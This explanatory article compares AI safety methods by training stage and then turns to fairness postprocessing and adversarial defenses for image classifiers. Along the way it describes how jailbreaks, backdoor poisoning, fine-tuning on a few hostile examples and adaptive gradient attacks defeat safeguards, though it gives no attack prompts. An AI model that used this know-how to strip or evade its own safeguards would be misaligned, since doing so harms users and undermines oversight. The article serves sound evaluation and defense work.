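# How to compare AI safety methods that act at different points in training and deployment

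## Where safety methods act and what a comparison has to measure

AI safety methods are techniques for keeping an AI model from producing harmful output or helping people do harm. Most recent work on them concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training text, train the model to refuse certain requests, alter the model after training, or leave it unchanged and put filters around it. Many developers combine several of these methods, which engineers call defense in depth.

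Researchers usually compare safety methods by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which an attack succeeds. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models and defenses against them, and found that 20 evaluated attacks by ASR alone. But ASR doesn't show how much a method requires, since a method that needs the whole training corpus can have the same low ASR as one that adds a few sentences of text.

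### From data collection to a user's query

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts well what comes next in a large collection of text. Data filtering acts before this step by removing documents on a dangerous subject, so that the model does not learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for areas of biology with possible weapons uses. They checked each document against a list of keywords, which cleared more than nine in ten, and their pipeline can pass the rest to a small text classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training took. That comparison favors the method a little, because it assumes the developer was going to pretrain a model anyway. A developer with a finished model would have to pretrain again, which in this case meant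 training a fairly small model of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The protection largely survives a release of the weights, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject.

Safety training comes next, because a freshly pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for harmful help. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case good answers and refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it toward the kind they rate highly. The developer needs the weights, the examples or ratings, and a lot of computing, and has to repeat the work for every new model. Running the model afterwards takes hardly any more computing than before. Other people can undo safety training if they can change the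 weights. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten hostile examples broke the refusals, and according to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), even well-meant fine-tuning can undo them by accident.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove harmful knowledge from a finished model. The developer assembles a "forget" set of harmful text and a "retain" set of harmless text, then trains the model so that its processing of the first changes while its processing of the second stays the same. In circuit breaking, a technique that O'Brien and colleagues tested alongside filtering, the developer trains small add-on weights at several layers of the network. These push the model's internal response to harmful text into a direction at right angles to the original one, which is meant to scramble it. The developer needs the model's weights and the two sets, but not the original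 corpus, and does this training only once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that attackers with the weights have reversed such changes by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

The remaining methods act when a user's query arrives. A safety prompt is text that the developer adds to the query. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) append one fixed example of a harmful request and its refusal, which makes every input slightly longer. They could use this method on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights are secret, because it needs access only to the text. The training-based defenses they compared it with ran only on models with public weights.

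Activation steering reaches inside the running model. At each layer the model turns its input into a long list of numbers, its activations. The developer collects activations from examples that show the wanted behavior, such as refusing, and from examples that do not, and subtracts the average of the second set from the average of the first. The result is a direction *d*. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) gives the standard form of the intervention:

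*h′ = h + λd*

Here *h* is the original activation, *h′* the steered one, and *λ* the steering strength. The developer needs access to the activations but does not retrain the model. Finding the direction takes some work beforehand. After that, steering only requires an addition at the chosen layers while the model writes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) warns that a direction taken from one dataset may not behave consistently on another.

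Finally, input filters screen the query, output filters screen the answer, and either can block the exchange. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added both to a Claude model in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The guarded system refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without filters. The filters increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Many filters need only text, but some, such as the one Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) propose in *GUARD-SLM*, read the model's activations. That filter stops a suspicious query before the model generates any text.

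Prompts, steering and filters are not stored in a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

### Where the border between the groups runs

Researchers mostly agree on which methods act at run time, but they disagree on how to classify the rest. Xu and colleagues sort defenses by the stage at which they act into five types: input filters, system prompts, fine-tuning, interventions during text generation, and output filters. They count unlearning as fine-tuning and have no separate class for filtering pretraining data. *SafeThinker* (2026) treats unlearning as a separate class alongside safety training and run-time intervention. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) draws the line much earlier, at the end of pretraining, and so calls ordinary safety fine-tuning "post-hoc alignment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with over 100 expert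 contributors, groups data curation, safety training and unlearning under "developing safer models" and separates them from monitoring and control during deployment.

Each scheme suits its purpose, but a reader who collects results by label will mix them up. To compare methods, it helps to divide them by the state of the model when the developer intervenes. A train-time method, such as data filtering or safety training, is applied while the developer trains the model. A post-hoc method, such as unlearning, is a separate change to the weights of a finished model. An inference-time method, such as a safety prompt, steering or a filter, acts when the model runs. By this rule, a company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it to refuse more is using a post-hoc method, even if the original developer used the same algorithm in safety training.

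| Method | Group | What the developer must have | When the cost falls | After a release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | train-time | training data and a pretraining run | before release | largely survives |
| Safety training | train-time | weights, example answers or ratings | before release | fine-tuning can undo it |
| Unlearning | post-hoc | weights, text to forget and to retain | once, after training | fine-tuning can undo it |
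| Safety prompt | inference-time | text | every query | users can omit it |
| Activation steering | inference-time | activations | once for the direction, then a little on every query | users can omit it |
| Input or output filter | inference-time | text, sometimes activations | every query | users can omit it |

The last column has had limited influence on practice so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveys what developers of downloadable models report about their safeguards, and none of them reports any training meant to resist tampering.

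### Attackers, judges and settings

A safety method tested against an attacker is called a defense, and the model without it is called the base model. The test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources it has. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, for example, the attacker wants harmful answers, sees only the conversation, and may adapt its messages from turn to turn. Xu and colleagues allow some attackers to see the weights but assume that none can fine-tune the model. A comparison under that assumption would give data filtering no credit for withstanding fine-tuning, even though this resistance is one of the best reasons to use it.

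Attacker access is the part of the threat model that most often differs between tests. A chatbot user sees only the model's outputs. Some programming interfaces also return the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, which an attacker can use to see whether a prompt is getting closer to working. A fine-tuning service lets a customer upload examples and have the company train a version of the model on them. An attacker who has the model's weights, which are public for Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, can do all of this without supervision, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

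The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attempted harmful goals on which an attack succeeds. It means little without the number of tries per goal. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a controlled test of 19 attacks and 15 defenses, Luo and Han (2026) sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to Vicuna, an open chatbot model from 2023. They counted a goal as achieved if any try succeeded, and the ASR was 58% with five tries per goal and 98% with eighty.

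A comparison also needs a judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, and the choice of judge can change the result. A simple program that looks for refusal phrases will count a rambling, useless answer as a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues instead had a language model write a checklist for each harmful question and graded answers by how many of the expected details they contained.

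A defense that blocked everything would have an ASR of zero, so a fair test also measures over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of harmless requests. The filters of Luo and Han, for example, rejected some harmless queries about the credit card details of fictional characters. Developers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, and the operating point is the setting that fixes this balance, such as a filter's threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned several filters so that each refused 0.1% of a public set of ordinary conversations before comparing how many attacks got through. In steering, the strength *λ* sets the operating point. In the *AlphaSteer* (2025) experiments, older steering methods performed worse on ordinary tasks as the strength increased, a loss that the paper's own method largely avoided. A defense with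 an adjustable setting therefore has a range of ASRs, and a published figure gives the ASR at only one setting.

The last distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defense under test. Cunningham and colleagues ran one when they tested new filters on about 7,000 exchanges written earlier by people trying to extract weapons information. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break their filters and offered up to $15,000 for success, which gave participants a reason to study what the filters missed. Defenses that look strong under static attacks have often failed under adaptive ones.

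### One column of success rates

The following results all come from careful work, and all describe a method that reduced some risk.

| Method and source | Result | Base model | Access the defender needs | Cost | Harm to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | low scores on risky biology questions through 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning | own model, 6.9 billion weights | training data | under 1% of training compute, plus pretraining itself | none observed on unrelated abilities |
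| Safety prompt (Luo and Han) | ASR down by 18.1% | Vicuna, GPT-3.5 | text | no extra model | answer quality down by 6.7% |
| Input filter, WildGuard (Luo and Han) | ASR down by 79.9% | Vicuna, GPT-3.5 | text | extra model of 7 billion weights | answer quality down by 9.6% |
| Output filter, LlamaGuard (Luo and Han) | ASR down by 67.0% | Vicuna, GPT-3.5 | text | extra model of 8 billion weights | answer quality down by 4.1% |
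| Filter on activations (Cunningham and colleagues) | ASR of about 1.4% | Claude Sonnet 4 | activations | close to zero per query | set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations |

The table's results are not directly comparable, so the activation filter's 1.4% does not show that it is the best method. That figure is an absolute ASR on recorded attacks in one field, while the figures from Luo and Han are relative reductions, averaged over five attacks they chose because they succeeded against undefended models. The row for data filtering has no ASR. The rows also differ in base model, the access the defender needs, the resources required, and harm to ordinary use, for which the table has three different measures. Even a single row can mix models, as Luo and Han measured the fall in ASR on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but the loss of answer quality on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The base model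 alone can greatly change an ASR. One of their attacks succeeded on every goal against an undefended Vicuna but on only 2% of the same goals against an undefended Llama 2.

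## Fairness corrections before, during and after training

Fairness researchers were debating the right stage at which to correct a model well before anyone was defending chatbots. A bank that trains a model to predict who will repay a loan often finds that the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The bank can try to fix this by changing the data, the training or the final decisions. This case shows how a comparison across stages can go wrong even when nobody is trying to defeat the fix.

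Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, repeated that comparison with 11,000 models. The simplest method, which is applied after training, matched or beat all the others they could test. They also identified two errors that distorted earlier comparisons, and both can occur just as easily in tests of AI safety methods.

### Three places to correct a model

Preprocessing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. Inprocessing changes the training process, usually by adding a constraint or a penalty for unequal errors between groups. Postprocessing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how its scores become decisions. For example, if a model estimates each loan applicant's probability of repaying, postprocessing sets the probability required for approval separately for each group.

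Preprocessing and inprocessing are train-time methods. Postprocessing, despite its name, is an inference-time method. It is close to choosing a filter's threshold.

The usual standard of fairness in this work is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced together with the threshold method. Among applicants who would in fact repay, the bank must approve the same share of every group. It must also approve the same share of every group among those who would default. Cruz and Hardt use a relaxed version with a slack *r*:

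*P(Ŷ = 1 given S = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 given S = b, Y = y) ≤ r*

*Ŷ* is the decision (1 for approval), *Y* is the true outcome and *S* is the group. The condition must hold for both outcomes and every pair of groups *a* and *b*. With *r* = 0 the rates are equal, and with *r* = 0.05 they may differ by up to five percentage points. The smallest *r* for which a model meets the condition is its constraint violation.

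Moving a group's threshold trades wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals, and two groups may have no useful combination of these error rates in common. Hardt and colleagues exactly equalize the rates by letting the bank decide some cases at random, which lowers accuracy in the groups that the model predicts better. Allowing a small difference between the groups' error rates can make the random decisions unnecessary, as it does at *r* = 0.05 in an example that Cruz and Hardt work through.

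### Two errors and a way to undo them

Most researchers, including Cruz, had assumed that postprocessing was too simple to be the best method. A year before the later study, *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) presented an inprocessing method and warned that postprocessing can be far from optimal because it acts only after the model has learned. The later study included FairGBM among the methods it compared.

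One of the errors was to compare methods at different levels of slack. Preprocessing and inprocessing rarely reach exact equality, so their results usually include some slack. Researchers typically ran postprocessing with none (*r* = 0), mainly because the popular software had no efficient way to allow any. This put postprocessing at a disadvantage, because it had to meet a stricter constraint than the other methods. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program (a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly) that finds the best thresholds for any chosen *r*.

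The other error was comparing methods that used different base models. If a new fairness method comes with a better underlying predictor, its results will look good for reasons unrelated to fairness. This is hard to correct for because a model trained under a constraint has no unconstrained version to compare it with.

Unprocessing takes the constrained model's scores and chooses a threshold for each group to maximize accuracy alone, with no limit on the gap between groups. In the notation above, it is postprocessing with *r* set to infinity. The result estimates how good the model's scores are once the fairness constraint is removed.

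Suppose that model A is an ordinary model and that model B was trained under a fairness constraint. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Accuracy | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| A as trained | 82% | 0.30 |
| B as trained | 79% | 0.05 |
| A unprocessed | 82% | 0.30 |
| B unprocessed | 80.5% | 0.27 |
| A postprocessed to *r* = 0.05 | 80% | 0.05 |

As trained, A is more accurate and B is fairer, so neither is better overall. Unprocessing barely changes A, since ordinary training already optimizes for accuracy. It raises B's accuracy to 80.5%, which is still below A's. A therefore has the better scores, which suggests postprocessing A instead of using B. The last row confirms this, since A is one percentage point more accurate than B at the same violation of 0.05.

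Suppose a researcher had compared B with a weaker ordinary model, postprocessed to exact equality, and had measured 77% for it. B would have seemed two points better, and the researcher would have credited the training method with a gap that came from the other model's poorer scores and stricter constraint.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used four standard types of model: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with two preprocessing and three inprocessing methods wherever the software allowed it. This gave 16 combinations, plus the four model types with no fairness method. On each dataset, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings for each of these 20 options, or 1,000 models in total.

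Five datasets came from a US census survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The researchers ran the experiments on all five with four racial groups and again with only the two largest, then added a smaller medical survey, for a total of 11,000 models.

On each dataset, they unprocessed all 1,000 models using validation data, which the models had not seen in training. They picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. Then they postprocessed this model to every level of slack, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

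The postprocessed model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness violation, within 95% confidence intervals. Its results formed the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without losing on another. This result is much firmer on the census data than on the medical survey, where there were few data and the intervals were so wide that models could count as matched despite large differences.

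Fairness methods applied before or during training still appeared to help on three of the five census datasets. The most accurate model had been trained on preprocessed data on two of these and with an inprocessing method on the third. On the other two datasets, it was a plain gradient-boosting model. Where the fairness methods helped, they had apparently produced better scores, which postprocessing could then use. One possible reason, according to Cruz and Hardt, is that some fairness methods use more computing.

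The methods differed greatly in computing time. Postprocessing added little to the time needed to train the base model, and most of that was spent computing scores. Solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds. Two of the inprocessing methods, exponentiated gradient and grid search, took 10 to 100 times as long as the base model because they train many models in sequence. In earlier measurements by Cruz and colleagues on the income dataset, training the whole set of plain models took 4.6 hours, compared with 9.9 hours for FairGBM and 99.4 hours for exponentiated gradient. A bank that changes the slack can also recompute thresholds in seconds, whereas a constrained model may need retraining.

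In the run with two groups, the most accurate unconstrained model already had a violation below 0.01 on two of the five datasets. Those datasets can't be used to compare fairness methods because there is so little violation left to reduce. Similarly, an attack that rarely works on an undefended model can't be used to rank defenses.

### Why the last stage was enough, and when it isn't

Hardt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that something like this should happen. Let *R\** be the best possible score, meaning the true probability of repayment given everything in the applicant's record. Let *R* be the score that the model actually gives. For losses between 0 and 1, the best postprocessed decision *Ŷ* satisfies

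*expected loss of Ŷ ≤ expected loss of Y\* + 2√2 · d(R, R\*)*

where *Y\** is the best decision rule of any kind that meets equalized odds. The distance *d* compares the shares of people above a threshold under the two scores, and takes the largest gap over all thresholds, groups and outcomes. If *d* is 0.01, postprocessing costs at most about 0.028 in expected loss, or fewer than three extra mistakes per hundred decisions.

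Waiting for the score before correcting for fairness loses nothing, because the true probability and the group together contain everything the record can reveal about the outcome. Any fair rule that uses the whole record can be turned into one that uses only the score and the group and has the same error rates. To do this, we replace each applicant's record, before applying the rule, with that of a random person who has the same true probability and belongs to the same group.

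The guarantee depends on having a good score. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases where postprocessing fails completely. In one version, half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, and one other feature matches it 80% of the time, independently. A yes-or-no model trained to make the fewest mistakes will use group membership alone and be right 90% of the time. Postprocessing then has only group membership to work with, so it can treat the groups equally only by ignoring the model, which leaves 50% accuracy. A model trained under the fairness constraint would use the other feature and get 80%.

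The failure disappears if the model reports probabilities. In the first group the true probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.69, depending on the other feature, and in the second they are about 0.31 and 0.03. A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second reproduces the 80% rule exactly. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) likewise guarantees optimality for postprocessing the best score, but not for postprocessing yes-or-no predictions. Scores do not help, however, if the model is too limited. Woodworth and colleagues show that a linear model limited to one feature will again use group membership and ignore the rest.

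Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. They suggest that gradient boosting gets close to the best possible score on tabular data like theirs. They did not test images or text, where a model may be much further from that score.

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested group thresholds on models that predict gender-correlated attributes from photographs of faces. The thresholds reduced the gap between men and women in the rate of correct positive predictions from 26.4 points to 3.9, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%. The best training method in the comparison left a gap of 6.5 points at 85.6% accuracy. Results on short texts were considerably weaker, probably because the data had too few positive examples to estimate the error rates well.

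Their work also suggests one reason why training methods struggle with large networks. A network that makes no errors on its training data has an error rate of zero for every group there, so a constraint on those rates has nothing to correct. Unequal error rates appear only on new data. Delaney and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing thresholds on data held back from training.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), a more recent benchmark, gives qualified support to late correction. The researchers trained models on artificial records, generated with noise to protect the privacy of real people, and applied eight fairness methods from all three stages. Postprocessing tended to give the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy. But in the main experiment, the postprocessing methods could be tuned on real records, while the models learned only from artificial ones. This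 access to real records probably helped postprocessing, so the researchers ran a further check with privacy-protected tuning data.

Combining stages is not always better than using one. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports experiments in which inprocessing followed by postprocessing generally gave results between those of the two methods used alone.

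### A twin that was never poisoned

Unprocessing corrects for the quality of the base model. Methods that retrain the model need a different control, because extra training can change performance whether or not it fixes the problem. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) studied this effect in defenses against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants by poisoning some of the training data. The model works normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in an image.

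Many defenses try to remove the backdoor by changing the finished model's weights, which makes them post-hoc methods. Fine-tuning or pruning would alter any model, with or without a backdoor, but leaderboards usually report how much accuracy the poisoned model loses on ordinary images, and readers attribute that loss to removing the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu therefore train a twin with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but almost no poisoned images, and apply the same defense to it. Their benchmark's software does not accept zero poisoning, so the twin gets at most ten poisoned images and must show an attack success rate below 5%. They call the twin's accuracy loss the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts.

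Their main grid used a simple patch attack called BadNets on small images, with eleven repetitions. These are the losses in percentage points of accuracy for four of the eight defenses, and the average for all but one:

| Defense | Loss of the poisoned model | Loss of the twin (tare) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD (distillation) | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| SAU (unlearning) | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
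| I-BAU (unlearning) | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Average of seven defenses | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.36 |

On average, most of the reported performance loss also appeared when the defense was applied to a matching model with no backdoor. The remaining 0.36 points had a confidence interval that included zero. The average excludes a defense called ABL, which ruined most of the matching models.

Xu, Xu and Zhu advise against treating the last column as the true loss of accuracy from removing the backdoor. The poisoned models started about two points less accurate than their clean twins. Some defenses bring every model to roughly the same final accuracy, so a model that starts lower loses less. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of removing the backdoor. The tare does show how much accuracy a clean model loses to the defense, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know whether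 a model is poisoned.

The starting point mattered even more elsewhere in the benchmark. For three of its sixteen attacks, the configuration file scheduled the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step) for epoch 100, when training ended. The cut therefore never took effect, and the models were undertrained. Fine-tuning then improved them, so the defense appeared to raise performance rather than lower it.

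To confirm that the schedule was the cause, Xu, Xu and Zhu swapped the schedules of two attacks and changed nothing else. WaNet originally had a broken schedule, and with a working one, the average tare of three defenses rose from −1.84 to +0.78 points. BadNets originally had a working schedule, and with the broken one, the average fell from +0.50 to −2.08 points. Of 132 individual results, 131 had the sign expected from the schedule.

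Of 48 papers proposing defenses, two relied on these undertrained models to claim that their defenses did not reduce accuracy. One of them, CGD, reported a 3.4% improvement in accuracy on WaNet. When Xu, Xu and Zhu ran CGD's code on matching models that had never been poisoned, accuracy rose by 2.43 points under the broken training schedule and fell by 0.41 points under a working one.

The control doesn't change how defenses against the same attack rank, because they all start from the same poisoned model and subtracting a common starting point leaves their order unchanged. It does affect comparisons between attacks and any claim that a defense doesn't lower performance. The amount of clean data also matters. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network and then retrains it, lowered the performance of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points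 with all of it.

### What carries over to language models

The base-model problem also applies to safety methods, since undefended models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 already differ greatly under the same attack. A rough counterpart of unprocessing is to turn off every defense that can be turned off, by loosening the filter's threshold until it blocks nothing, setting the steering strength to zero, and deleting the safety prompt. The resulting models can then be tested alone and behind the same filter. Safety methods would be compared at equal over-refusal, just as fairness methods are compared at equal slack.

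The twin is most useful for methods that change weights. Suppose unlearning removes dangerous biology from a model and its general abilities drop by two points. A developer could run the same procedure on a model that never learned the biology, such as one pretrained on filtered data, to see how much of the drop occurs even when there is nothing to remove. Unlearning researchers already use models retrained without the unwanted data to judge how well a model has forgotten it. But they still measure lost ability against the model before unlearning, as Xu, Xu and Zhu point out.

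Xu, Xu and Zhu also tried the twin on a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a planted backdoor. The defended model lost about 11.5 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which was about 1.4 points more than the twin did. They treat this result as exploratory because they ran the defenses at settings too damaging for real use.

Unprocessing in the strict sense works only on methods with a score and a threshold, such as filters. Safety training changes the probabilities of all the answers a model might write, so there is no threshold to move back to recover the original model. The developer has to keep the earlier weights and test them instead.

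The finding that fairness corrections after training are enough does not apply to defenses against adaptive attackers. It relies on scores that are close to the best possible for a fixed population, and people in a census survey do not rewrite their records to get a wrong score. Adaptive attackers search for inputs that a filter scores wrongly, so a filter that is nearly perfect on ordinary traffic can still fail against them.

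## Test-time defenses for image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, though people still see the same object. Defenses that act when the model runs looked far better in the papers that introduced them than in later tests. This happened even though researchers had agreed early on how much an attacker may change an image, which should have made results easy to compare.

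### A limit on each pixel

A digital image is a list of color values, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation *δ* to the image *x*, under the condition

*‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε*

which means that no single value may change by more than *ε*. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. A value of 100 on the ordinary scale from 0 to 255 could then become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker usually also knows the whole model, including its weights. Changes this small should not alter the true class, so the test needs no separate judge: the attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong label.

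Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. A high figure is good, unlike a high ASR. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for large networks, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still gets right. This count gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the model on more images, so a poor attack makes a defense look more robust than it is.

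Adversarial training is the standard train-time method. The developer looks for weights *θ* that

*minimize the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]*

where *f* is the model, *y* the correct label and *L* the loss, a measure of error. In practice, the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the altered images. This is expensive, but classifying an image afterwards takes no extra computing. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary network of a common design, WideResNet-28-10, gets 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and none under attack. The best adversarially trained network of that design, which also had 20 million synthetic training images, gets 92.16% and 67.73%.

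Other defenses act at each query. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) calls adversarial training proactive and these defenses reactive. A reactive defense can protect a trained classifier without retraining it, but classifying each image then takes more computation.

### Nine defenses under new attacks

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine such defenses. Seven purify the input, meaning they alter the image before it reaches the classifier. The other two adapt the model's internal processing to each image. All nine run an iterative procedure, seven need an additional network, and three involve randomness.

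The table includes a column that earlier papers often lacked, for the robust accuracy of the static model, which is the underlying classifier without the test-time defense. All accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10, and the last column compares each defense's running time with the static model's.

| Defense | What it does to each image | Claimed | Re-measured | Static model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
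| SODEF | passes its features through a differential-equation layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | corrects activations at each layer | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| HD | alters it to weaken wrong decisions | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | raises confidence in the model's first guess | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Online purification | makes predictions agree on two altered copies | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
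| ATLD+ | moves it toward what a second network rates as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| AID-purifier | does the same in several steps | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | restores natural structure, using other images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| ADP | adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The closed-loop control row uses a weaker limit than the other rows, 2/255, and Croce and colleagues got only 34.5% when they repeated the method's original test. They ran contrastive purification on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have hurt its results.

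In five rows the static model was already robust. None of those five defenses improved its measured robustness, and four lowered it. AID-purifier lowered it by 5.5 points, but the other three lowered it by only one or two, which is weak evidence of harm when most of the tests used 1,000 images. However, every figure is an upper bound on true robustness, and the defended systems are harder to attack well, so their true robustness may be further below the measured value than the static models' is.

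The remaining four defenses started from models with little or no robustness. Three gained less than six points. ADP gained 33.7 points over an unprotected classifier, though adversarial training achieves much more without slowing the model down. The paper's conclusion that no defense significantly improved on static ones is therefore right for developers who can use adversarial training, but it understates ADP's value to those who can't retrain their model.

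Croce and colleagues had to choose a different attack for almost every defense. One defense, Anti-adversary, makes the classifier more confident in its first guess, so it almost never changes the answer. It only hides the small changes in confidence that many attacks follow. An attack that used only the final label succeeded equally often with and without Anti-adversary.

Much of SODEF's apparent gain came from a default setting in the attack software. Its developers created adversarial examples on the static model and then tested the defended model on them. But the software returned the original image whenever the attack failed to fool the static model, so many of the test images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with that default and 52.2% when they kept the altered images.

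Researchers later saw similar falls when they attacked defenses for language models adaptively.

### Why gradients mislead a standard attack

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each color value changed a little. The attacker nudges the image in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats. If a purifier *T* comes first, the chain rule gives the gradient as

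*∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Kᵀ g*

Here *g* is the gradient at the purified image, and each matrix *J* describes how one of the purifier's *K* steps passes on a small change. A long product of matrices can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. If every step shrank a change by 10%, 100 steps would reduce it to about 0.003% of its original size.

The usual way of computing the matrix product also takes a lot of memory, because it stores every intermediate step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports a test in which this method ran out of memory after 150 steps, far short of the 1,500 that the target purifier takes. Researchers have often avoided the problem by leaving the matrices out, as if the purifier passed the image through unchanged, but the resulting attack direction may do little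 against the real system.

A purifier that draws fresh noise each time it runs has a different gradient each time, so an attack step that helps against one draw may do nothing against the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even the average can point the wrong way, and attacks selected purifications instead. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that such refinements made attacks weaker once the gradients were corrected.

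Du and colleagues show how much measured robustness depends on the gradient the attack uses. They tested DiffPure, a well-known purifier from 2022, with two attacks on the same CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 86% when the attack left out the purifier's matrices and 42% when it used exact gradients. They saved memory by recomputing each step as needed, which roughly doubled the running time.

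### The leaderboard's three rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a leaderboard designed so that one standard test can rank every entry. It admits only classifiers that have useful gradients, involve no randomness, and run no optimization loop when they classify an image. The paper excludes other defenses because they often block standard attacks without becoming much more robust. RobustBench's documentation lists the same rules, with an exception for defenses with a provable guarantee.

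The standard test is AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that need no tuning. The first three use gradients, and the last uses only the model's output scores. Each later attack targets the images on which the earlier ones failed. If the last attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software warns that the gradients may be misleading. Its creators added this warning after studying a network whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack reduced it to 7.4%.

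The leaderboard also records the lowest figure from any other attack, which matters most for components added to an already robust model. SODEF was accepted onto the leaderboard, although Croce and colleagues later classed it as an iterative test-time defense. MeanSparse, an operator added after training, has three entries on the leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

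| Added component | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse on the top model, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on another model, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

Under AutoAttack alone, every add-on seems to help, and MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 ranking. After adaptive attacks, each system with an add-on scores below its own base model. A standard test can therefore rank add-ons incorrectly even with strict rules, and comparing each system with its base model reveals the error. *VanillaBench* (2026) similarly criticizes RobustBench for lacking undefended models, which readers could use to judge the loss of clean accuracy.

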